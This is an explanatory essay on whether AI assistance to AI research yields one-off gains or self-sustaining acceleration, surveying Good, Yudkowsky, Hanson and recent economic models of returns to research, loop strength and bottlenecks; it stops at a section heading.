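# Occasional self-improvement gains and self-sustaining improvement loops in AI

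## How a single gain differs from a self-sustaining loop

AI systems now do part of the work of building AI systems. They write code for the companies that train them, run experiments and look for cheaper ways to train the next model. Some of this help is a bounded gain, which raises capability once without making later improvements come faster. Some of it may speed up research by a steady factor. Since the 1960s, a few writers have also expected self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. A steady speed-up and a self-sustaining acceleration can look the same on a chart in their first months.

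Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a test that shows the simplest case. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. A footnote adds that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up.

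Even so, suppose the result did carry over, and Claude made one step in training its successor 52 times faster. If that step used to take 10 days of a 100-day run, the run would now take a little over 90 days. Further speedups to the same step could never bring the total saving above 10 days.

For progress to keep accelerating, four more conditions have to hold. The time saved has to go into making the successor more capable, not just finishing it sooner. The successor has to be better at AI research in particular, and that advantage has to extend to the work that fills the other 90 days. The advantage also has to outweigh whatever makes each improvement harder to find than the last. If any of these conditions fails, there may still be a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes an input to its next round, but progress won't keep accelerating.

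### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

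Given Good's definition, the steps before the last are hard to fault, but the last step, the explosion, doesn't follow. A machine may be able to design a better one, but the design could take a long time or the improvement could be small. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good's line and answer that the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds back the whole process.

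In a hypothetical example, each machine does research 10 per cent faster than its predecessor, and the first redesign takes 12 months. If every redesign takes 5 per cent more work than the one before, successive redesigns take 12, 11.5 and 10.9 months, and the times keep shrinking. If every redesign takes 20 per cent more work, they take 12, 13.1 and 14.3 months, so progress slows even though each machine still designs a better one, as Good supposed. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed an ever-growing research effort, so the second case is plausible.

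Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, turned Good's argument into a scenario. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described a single "seed AI", designed to improve itself, that would reach superintelligence through "recursive self-enhancement". He considered a very rapid takeoff the most likely outcome, not just a cautious assumption for designers to make. The now common phrase "recursive self-improvement" probably comes from him, though Cunningham and colleagues call its origin unclear. In a post titled *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), he argued that a process good at improving other processes, once applied to itself, should either flatline or "FOOM" (explode). He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

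Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates the difference between one gain and a loop with an imagined friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. Urged to invest, the friend buys one $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, spends the $500 too, and declares that he has harnessed the power of recursion. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his income rises only once, to $100,500, and stays there. Only if he reinvested the payments, and then the payments on those, would his income compound. Yudkowsky puts the self-optimising compiler in the same class as the single bond. A compiler is a program that translates code into a form machines can run. One that optimises itself becomes faster once, but repeating the process brings no further gain.

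The same essay contains a test for telling a strong loop from a weak one, which is to change the output that feeds back into the process and see how much the rate of progress changes. Chip engineers use computers to design computers, so a loop exists. Yudkowsky asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old machines, or received machines from ten years ahead. He guessed that chip performance, which was doubling every 18 months, would double every 19 months with the older machines or every 17 with the newer ones. He admitted that he couldn't really answer the question because he didn't work at Intel, and one commenter objected that nobody could simulate modern chip designs on hardware that old. The guess may well be wrong, but the test doesn't depend on it. The equivalent test for AI would be to give a laboratory next year's model today and measure how much sooner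 the model after that appears.

Yudkowsky contrasted this with a case in which the engineers are software running on the chips they design. The first doubling in chip speed takes 18 months, the next takes 9, and the next four and a half, so speed grows without limit within three years. Yudkowsky said he didn't expect this to happen. He used the example to show how differently growth behaves when the system being improved is also doing the improving.

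An objection in the comments, which holds up well, is that "recursive" can be defined in two ways. It can mean accelerating growth, in which case it is an open question whether any given scenario is recursive, or it can mean a loop of factors that each encourage the next, in which case it is an open question whether the loop accelerates, since some such loops don't. The commenter, whom Yudkowsky's reply addresses as "Robin", is evidently the economist Robin Hanson, his main opponent in the long debate that *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Dai and Crowley) dates to late 2008. Yudkowsky largely granted the point, replying that most AIs wouldn't take off and that a process folded in on itself can stall for a very long time if its output is flat.

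### One phrase, several meanings

Eighteen years later, people still disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. A note by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, researchers at METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI systems, compares how people use the term. According to the note, everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models improve, but they differ on how strong or complete that feedback must be. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert, another AI researcher, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Favaro and Clark use it to mean an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement.

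Two other papers belong with the first group. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the RAND Corporation, uses the phrase for AI systems that contribute to their own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), deliberately uses the broadest definition. It includes cases where humans still do almost all of the work, cases where progress only speeds up by some multiple, and cases where the gains quickly fade.

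This makes headlines hard to interpret. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and told readers this is called recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic's own essay defined the phrase as full autonomy and added, "We are not there yet". According to the June 2026 overview *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI wrote that it too saw "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems. That claim is almost trivially true in Karpathy's sense of the term but would be startling in Favaro and Clark's. As late as October 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

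Cunningham and Whitfill stopped using the phrase as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is, and whether it is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In the formal models, "intelligence explosion" means that capability grows without limit in finite time, but people also use it more loosely for very rapid progress driven by AI. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. Modellers expect their equations to stop matching reality before that point, and care about how well the equations fit until then.

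### Why full automation is not enough

AI doing all the research would not necessarily accelerate progress, although the full-autonomy meaning encourages that assumption, which Good also made. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Even then, a company might keep employing people because adoption is slow or a regulator requires it.

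Suppose a company replaces all of its thousand researchers with AI systems that do the same work at the same speed and cost. Next year's progress will be about what it would have been anyway. If the AI systems are twice as productive as the people they replaced, progress moves to a faster pace. The pace keeps rising only if each round of discoveries adds enough research capacity to offset the greater difficulty of the next. If it doesn't, or if all experiments must share a fixed stock of chips, progress can slow down even in a fully automated laboratory.

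Full automation isn't strictly necessary either. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds human labour fixed, but not necessarily at zero. A laboratory whose staff never grew could in principle accelerate through its AI systems alone, as long as the staff didn't become a bottleneck, a scarce input that limits overall progress however much the other inputs grow. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on the combined strength of its links, for which economists have an exact condition.

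### Four paths that begin alike

On a hypothetical measure, ordinary progress adds 10 points a year, so the totals after one, two and three years are 10, 20 and 30. AI then starts to help in one of four ways.

| What AI's help does | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a single gain of 5 points | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| Doubles the speed of progress for good | 20 | 40 | 60 |
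| Doubles the speed at first, then fades | 20 | 35 | 46 |
| Doubles the speed at first, then compounds | 20 | 45 | 76 |

Each year's gain is a quarter smaller than the last on the fading path, on its way back to the ordinary 10, and a quarter larger on the compounding path. After one year the constant, fading and compounding paths all stand at 20, so one year of data can't separate them, however precise the data are. A single gain of 10 points instead of 5 would also have reached 20.

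By the second year, the three paths have spread only to 35, 40 and 45, a gap that a noisy measure could easily blur. The compounding path can also turn into a growth spurt, a period of acceleration that ends at a ceiling or a bottleneck, and its first three years may show no sign of that ending. Ord argues more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He would still count signs of strengthening feedback as limited evidence for one.

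The compounding row represents a self-sustaining acceleration only if outside inputs stayed fixed, because a company that speeds up its progress by buying more chips and hiring more staff can produce the same numbers. In recent years these inputs have grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

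In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark write that even if Claude never acquires good judgment about which research to pursue, their evidence "still implies compounding acceleration", because Claude handles most of the execution and each engineer can therefore steer far more work than before. But that reason supports the second row of the table, a higher and constant speed. To support the fourth row, they would have to show that the multiple itself keeps rising, and that it rises because of earlier gains that AI made. The figure on Anthropic's coding test did rise, from 3 to 52 times, but this is little evidence about the cause.

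A constant speed-up could still do harm. Ord observes that if AI made progress ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

### What researchers measure

The points in the table could represent any of several measures that researchers use. One is algorithmic efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given capability. It doubles when the computing power needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple illustration using the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

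Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model, while experiment compute goes into testing ideas beforehand. Experiment compute is much the larger share. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs in 2024. An AI system that thinks up ideas faster than the chips can test them will therefore gain less than its speed suggests.

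Two measures describe what the finished models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute software tasks in March 2024, a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks.

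Whether progress appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved along a roughly straight line on the usual Elo scale, but Elo is logarithmic, and the same progress looks exponential when Ord restates it as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, Yudkowsky's reinvested bonds earn more dollars each year while their percentage growth stays constant. Cunningham and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which growth accelerates only if the percentage rate itself rises. The compounding path meets that standard if its points are logarithmic, with every 10 points representing one more doubling, for example, but it may not if the points measure the raw quantity.

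Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of reliability. As a system's success rate on one kind of task nears 100 per cent, its mean time between failures on that kind of task approaches infinity. An infinite time horizon would likewise mean perfect reliability on routine professional computer work. A system could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

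Neither measure shows what caused a rise. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development. Measuring that requires records from inside the companies, but Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much research the companies have automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in models came from ideas that AI produced.

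## Mathematical models of when improvement feeds on itself

Whether progress accelerates by itself depends on whether better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. Economists had an equation for that difficulty long before AI did any research. Charles Jones published it in 1995, in work on why economies that employed more and more researchers had not grown faster and faster. With A for algorithmic efficiency and E for research effort, the equation is:

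rate of improvement in A = δ × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster improvements come when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the pace only 1.4 times as fast, because people duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder improvements become as A rises. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same absolute amount to A every year, so its percentage growth halves each time A doubles. With a higher β, growth falls more steeply. The constant δ (delta) only sets the overall pace.

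If β is above zero, efficiency grows by a smaller and smaller percentage when the team stays fixed, and only rising effort can hold the growth rate steady. A 1 per cent increase in effort raises the growth rate by λ per cent of its value, while a 1 per cent increase in efficiency lowers it by β per cent. The growth rate therefore stays constant when efficiency grows λ/β times as fast as effort.

That ratio, λ divided by β, is the return to research, r. Eth and Davidson (2025) describe r in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* as the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at that rate too, so both descriptions give the same number. When r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times the cumulative effort, while an r of 2 means that doubling cumulative effort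 doubles efficiency twice.

### When AI supplies all the effort

So far, the amount of research effort hasn't depended on A. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* both make this substitution, which turns the Jones equation into:

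rate of improvement in A = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each time A doubles, this rate is multiplied by 2^(λ − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. Successive doublings therefore take less time if λ is larger than β, which means r is above 1, and more time if λ is smaller than β.

With β equal to 1 and a first doubling that takes a time T, the doublings run as follows.

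| Return to research | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.7 | 1.23T | 2.3T | 6.5T | about 30T |
| r = 1 | T | T | T | 10T |
| r = 1.3 | 0.81T | 0.44T | 0.15T | about 4.7T |

Ten doublings make efficiency about a thousand times higher. If the first doubling takes a year, all ten take roughly 30 years when each is slower than the last, 10 years when they all take the same time, and a little under 5 years when each is faster than the last. The length of the second doubling differs by only a few months between the three cases.

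Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the pair takes three months. If the one after that needs 18, four researchers take four and a half months, and progress keeps slowing. If instead the second doubling needs only three papers and each later one needs 50 per cent more than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months.

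Ideas get harder to find whether improvement is occasional or self-sustaining. Improvement sustains itself when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down when it takes more, because each doubling also doubles the workforce.

AI software progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles out. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, Eth and Davidson calculate that AI software improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They liken this, very roughly, to the current yearly growth in the capacity of leading AI systems from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

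Their doublings lengthen by 35 per cent each time, compared with 23 per cent in the table at the same r, because they set λ = 1, which puts β at about 1.43. With those values, ten doublings take 53T instead of 30T. The value of r determines whether doublings get shorter or longer, but how quickly they do so depends on the separate values of λ and β.

### Why the curve never reaches infinity

In the table's last row, the doublings shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them take a total of only 5.3T. If the first takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after five years and four months, which is impossible. The laboratory would have only 21 hours to find, test and deploy the improvements for the thirtieth doubling, which would bring the total efficiency gain to about a billionfold.

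Ord compares such equations to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process that later levels off. Physical limits and the length of a development cycle are two reasons the equations can stop fitting.

In the equation, every improvement feeds back into research at once, but a laboratory first has to train the improved system, check it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every generation takes at least a month, a year contains at most 12 of them, and 12 finite improvements add up to a finite improvement.

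Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose the rate of improvement is proportional to A × log(A) instead of a power of A. Starting from 2, A could then rise to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 over equal intervals of time. Each doubling takes less time than the last, but A is finite at every date. The standard equation can't produce this kind of growth, because any exponent above one makes A reach infinity in finite time.

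Ord argues that this intermediate behavior, which might seem to require a narrow family of equations, looks improbable only to someone who has already assumed a power law and is guessing at the exponent. Economists use the power law largely because it is flexible and convenient, and nobody has established that AI research follows one. An r above 1 is therefore better evidence that progress would accelerate under full automation than that it would follow the equation's particular curve.

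### From efficiency to capability and back

Treating research effort as proportional to algorithmic efficiency (E proportional to A) requires several assumptions. Algorithmic efficiency measures the computing power needed to train a model, whereas the number of AI systems doing research depends on the computing power needed to run them. Eth and Davidson expect training and running efficiency to improve at similar rates, and point out that a developer can also use more efficient training to build a larger and more capable model. But Epoch AI warns that data on training efficiency don't exactly match what the equation requires.

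Another assumption is that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If only the total amount of AI labour matters, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rejects this as implausible. It instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of computing power on those tasks. If AI can do 60 per cent of the tasks, more copies will finish those tasks sooner, but they can't do the rest.

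Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption by breaking the step into links. Higher algorithmic efficiency raises the models' capability, higher capability adds to research effort, and more effort raises efficiency again. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities along a chain multiply, so if 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and each 1 per cent of capability adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, then 1 per cent more efficiency adds 0.4 per cent to effort.

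For growth to accelerate, a 1 per cent rise in A has to increase the rate of improvement by more than 1 per cent. In the Jones equation, A does this partly by itself, with an exponent of 1 − β, and partly through research effort, with λ multiplied by the response of effort to efficiency. The condition is therefore:

(1 − β) + λ × (response of effort to efficiency) > 1

Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β leaves r multiplied by the response of effort to efficiency. Splitting that response into its links gives the three-factor condition of Cunningham and colleagues:

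return to research × response of effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The left-hand side is the loop strength. With the 0.4 from the example above, r would have to exceed 2.5 for progress to accelerate by itself.

Under full automation with AI labour proportional to A, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent. The last two factors then multiply to one, and the condition simplifies to "r exceeds one". This simpler condition doesn't apply to a laboratory where people still do much of the work, because a gain in efficiency there usually raises research effort less than proportionally. Such a laboratory could have an r of 1.3 and still be far below the threshold. The table of doubling times still applies to it, with β kept at 1, if loop strength replaces r.

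The product of the last two factors can also exceed one if better algorithms make AI researchers cleverer as well as more numerous. An r of 0.7 would then be enough, provided that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency added more than 1.43 per cent to research effort. Ord regards the efficiency-only model as something of a lower bound because AI could work on its own intelligence instead of its running costs. By the same reasoning as the objection about students and Radford, adding researchers may help less than the simple model implies, while improving their quality may help more.

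Even full automation doesn't guarantee that research effort grows as fast as efficiency, because research needs experiments as well as labour. Suppose the two count equally, so that doubling AI labour alone multiplies research effort by 1.4, and the chips for experiments stay fixed. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds only half a per cent to effort, and the threshold for r rises from 1 to 2. If better algorithms also cut the computing power each experiment needs in the same proportion, the threshold would return to 1. Epoch AI considers it possible that software progress doesn't reduce that computing power by much, in which case its own simple model overstates the case for an explosion.

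Capability has no natural unit, so a score on one index could be the square of a score on another. Squaring the score doubles the response of capability to efficiency and halves the response of effort to capability, which leaves the loop strength unchanged. Researchers can therefore estimate the loop strength without agreeing on a measure of intelligence, as long as each uses one measure consistently.

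Only abilities that help improve AI algorithms contribute to the loop. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI keeps improving at well-defined optimisation work while abilities with wider economic value lag behind. The condition would then hold for algorithmic efficiency, but AI's usefulness in medicine or law might grow at its usual pace.

### A reproduction number for research

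An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, applies a similar number to AI research. It compares how much a small gain in capability helps later research with how much harder it makes the next gain:

reproduction number = potential gain × share that gets through ÷ added difficulty

The potential gain is the increase in research productivity that better AI would bring if none of it were lost. The share that gets through is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after evaluation, integration, training and deployment. Suppose one step up in capability could raise research productivity by 6 per cent, half of this gets through, and the step makes further progress 4 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 3 divided by 4, or 0.75, and the effects of the gain fade from one development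 cycle to the next. If the company improves its review process so that four fifths gets through, the number rises to 1.2 and small gains grow, even though the model is no more capable than before.

This is why Burtsev argues that the threshold isn't at any particular level of intelligence. He also argues that a strong loop can include people, since a company that efficiently checks and integrates AI's contributions may adopt more of them than a highly autonomous system whose output keeps failing its evaluations.

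If capability means the logarithm of A, the reproduction number in the Jones equation equals the loop strength. The added difficulty is then β, and the gain that gets through is λ times the response of effort to efficiency. Burtsev calls his condition closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues. He mainly adds an account of how the loop looks from outside, before and after it crosses the threshold.

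Crossing this threshold produces no jump. Take β equal to 1 again and a first doubling of 12 months. At a laboratory with a loop strength of 0.95, the second doubling takes 12.4 months. At one with a loop strength of 1.05, it takes 11.6 months. Progress is slowing at the first laboratory and has begun to amplify itself at the second, but no current measure of AI progress could reliably distinguish them over two years, so a system can be self-amplifying well before anyone sees it accelerate.

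Progress can also be fast without being self-amplifying. In Burtsev's basic model, more chips, money or staff speed up both the feedback and the growth in difficulty, so they change the pace but not the reproduction number. Suppose a rich laboratory has a loop strength of 0.7 and a first doubling of two months, while a poor one has a loop strength of 1.3 and a first doubling of a year. After 12 months, the rich laboratory has doubled its efficiency four times and the poor one once. Anyone comparing their progress at that point would worry more about the rich laboratory, but the poor one completes its tenth doubling after 56 months, about five months before the rich one, and is still speeding up.

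Delay makes amplification harder to see and limits its speed. Burtsev shows that a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an early lead can grow by at most half every six months. To go faster, the laboratory would have to shorten the cycle or strengthen the loop. Ord reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument, about generation time.

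Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, capability took 96 years to cover 80 per cent of the distance to an assumed ceiling. When he added feedback with a reproduction number that stayed below one throughout, it took 74 years. In another run, the number rose slightly above one and fell back well before the halfway point. That brief episode, together with the weaker feedback around it, moved the halfway point from year 24 to year 13.

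The specific years are not very informative, because Burtsev set the pace of the no-feedback run to match surveys of when experts expect human-level AI and chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour. The runs do show that feedback below the threshold of one can still matter.

### Several weak loops can make a strong one

Laboratories learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's tools, so a loop can span more than one laboratory. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 on their own, and each also gains 0.4 units from every unit of progress at the other. If both advance by one unit, each then gains 0.7 units from its own progress and 0.4 from the other's, for a total of 1.1. Because this total is above 1, gains grow across the pair, though they would fade in either laboratory alone.

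For larger networks, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix and takes its dominant eigenvalue, which is the factor by which the most strongly self-reinforcing mix of gains multiplies in each round. In one of his scenarios, three research groups, all individually below the threshold, get from the halfway point to 80 per cent of the ceiling in 2.8 years. Three laboratories that are more secretive, the strongest of them exactly at the threshold, take 6.1 years, although they put in more effort and have shorter development cycles. These values are invented too, but the arithmetic implies that measuring companies separately, even all of them, wouldn't show whether the industry as a whole has crossed the threshold.

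Loops can also run through other fields of research and through the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study a network of research sectors in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software might help engineers design better chips, which would let the software run more experiments. Higher economic output also pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns.

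Cunningham and colleagues use this framework to derive a condition for AI improvement to feed on itself. In the core loop, capable AI improves algorithms without any extra money. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which buys chips and data. Some of these go into training the next model, which raises capability without any new algorithm. Others go into experiments or running AI researchers, which raises capability through better algorithms. The strengths of the core loop and these two routes must sum to more than one.

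Suppose a 1 per cent rise in capability eventually leads to a further 0.6 per cent through the core loop, 0.3 per cent through chips and data for training, and 0.2 per cent through chips for research. With only one of these loops, the gains would die away. Together they return 1.1 per cent, so each round of gains is larger than the last. In this example, AI research isn't productive enough to sustain an acceleration on fixed hardware, but an acceleration could still happen through the three loops combined.

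A loop in which AI's own earnings pay for more computing power would be self-sustaining in a wider sense than one that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Computing power that investors pay for, in the hope of later earnings, is still an outside input. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies finance most of their spending from outside investment, not from revenue. A rise in spending on chips is therefore weak evidence that the economic loop is strong, unless better models persuade investors to pay.

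The economic loop may also be weaker for the industry than for one company. One company can spend its extra revenue on chips without raising their price much, but if every company does this, the price will probably rise and each dollar will buy fewer chips. In their condition, Cunningham and colleagues assume that investment in chips and data grows one-for-one with output, which would be too optimistic if chip factories or power stations can't keep up.

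Economic loops are also slower. A software improvement can spread through a company in days, while a data centre takes years to build. Cunningham and colleagues leave out the economic loops when they try to put numbers into their model, partly for this reason and partly for simplicity. The sum of the strengths tests whether growth eventually accelerates, and it doesn't depend on how long each round takes.

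Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5 per cent of research automated in other sectors, capability in the model became infinite within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but how fast companies can automate the remaining tasks is one of the main points in dispute.

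### From conditions to measurements

The models establish what a self-sustaining acceleration requires, but they cannot determine whether the loop strength is above one in any real laboratory. The data on r come from a period when people did nearly all the research, so to apply them to AI, Cunningham and colleagues have to assume that human and AI effort run into the same diminishing returns. They also have to assume that progress has been growing at a roughly constant rate. They acknowledge that a strong loop would break that assumption, so the method may be least reliable when the loop is strong, which is when people most need it.

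How research effort responds to capability is even harder to estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on it. Burtsev writes that existing data also don't separately identify the potential gain, the share that gets through or the added difficulty in his model.

Elasticities can be used without knowing the full equation for AI research. It would be enough to measure how much research effort rises when a slightly better model arrives. The result would hold only for that moment, because elasticities can fall as a bottleneck tightens or rise as AI takes over more tasks. To learn how far extra AI labour can make up for scarce experiment compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomised amounts of both, which they admit would be expensive. Their cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with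 twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

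## Why an acceleration can run out

Loop strength may not stay above one. It is a product of elasticities, and if one of them falls far enough, progress no longer sustains its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues consider such temporary growth spurts likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than with others.

### When AI improves only one part

Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes whose computing costs add up. The efficiency of the whole, A, then depends on the efficiencies of the two processes:

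1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI can improve A₂ but not A₁. If both start at 2, each process uses half a unit of computing power, the whole uses one unit, and A is 1. A tenfold gain in A₂ cuts the second process's use from 0.5 units to 0.05, so the total falls to 0.55 and A rises to about 1.8. Even if the second process needed no computing power, the first would still need half a unit, so A could never exceed 2.

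The link from A₂ to A weakens during the tenfold gain. At the start, a 1 per cent gain in A₂ raises A by 0.5 per cent. By the end, it raises A by only 0.09 per cent. If the other links stayed the same, this would reduce a loop strength of 2 to below 0.4.

A temporary acceleration can look self-sustaining while it lasts. Suppose the process AI can improve accounts for 90 per cent of the cost at first, and each doubling of its efficiency takes a quarter less time than the one before, regardless of what happens to the rest of the cost.

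| Doubling of the improved process | Time it takes | Efficiency of the whole afterwards | Monthly growth of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 1.8 | 5.1% |
| Second | 9 months | 3.1 | 6.0% |
| Third | 6.8 months | 4.7 | 6.5% |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 6.4 | 6.3% |
| Fifth | 3.8 months | 7.8 | 5.4% |
| Sixth | 2.8 months | 8.8 | 4.2% |

Anyone who measured only the whole would see it accelerate for about 28 months. Its growth then slows, even though the improved process is still speeding up, because the cost that AI can't reduce is by then about half of the remaining cost.

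The spurt could continue if AI began to improve the other process too. But Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a change takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in redesigning a model's basic architecture. If they are right, the process limiting overall progress will tend to be one that AI is bad at improving, and the pause before the next spurt could be long.

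### When AI does only some of the research

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks and AI makes 80 per cent of the work instantaneous. The rest still takes two weeks, so the project goes at most five times faster. If AI does its share ten times faster instead of instantly, the project takes 2.8 weeks, which is only about 3.6 times faster.

Eth and Davidson point out that when AI takes over most tasks, researchers can concentrate on those that only people can do. The fivefold limit already includes this effect, because researchers who used to spend a fifth of their time on the remaining steps now spend all of it on them and so complete five times as many projects.

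A better reply is that the automated share of research needn't stay at 80 per cent. At 90 per cent the limit on the speed-up is ten times, and at 99 per cent it is a hundred. Going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles the limit, just as going from nothing to 50 per cent does. Research could therefore speed up only modestly for years and then much more as AI took over the last few steps. A laboratory that has automated most of its research may also still be far slower than full automation would allow.

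In the economist Benjamin Jones's model, set out in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the effect of AI on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. The fivefold limit assumes the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which every project needs all the original steps in the same proportions. A laboratory might instead use what AI does quickly to avoid some of the slow steps. For example, it might have AI analyse old experiments more thoroughly so that people have to supervise fewer new ones.

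### Ceilings

Some improvements have a natural limit. A kernel is a small program that carries out a particular calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of what the hardware can do, no programmer, human or AI, can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. If an AI system speeds it up by 60 per cent this year, later work can add at most another 25 per cent.

Low ceilings on many components don't necessarily mean a low ceiling on AI as a whole, because researchers can replace a method that has reached its limit. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may continue to do so. Eth and Davidson accept that research must eventually stop producing gains if the stock of chips is fixed, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI systems that can automate research. They argue that humans are probably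 just the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible. They also expect that training the first AI systems able to automate research will take far more computation than a human brain performs by adulthood, which would leave a lot of room for more efficient learning.

Forethought, the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's report, assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that efficiency could rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion after full automation before reaching effective limits. This range is an input to its simulation, not a measurement. The comparison with the brain suggests that much more efficient learning is possible, but not that AI researchers could achieve it quickly with the chips they have.

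### Easy finds go first

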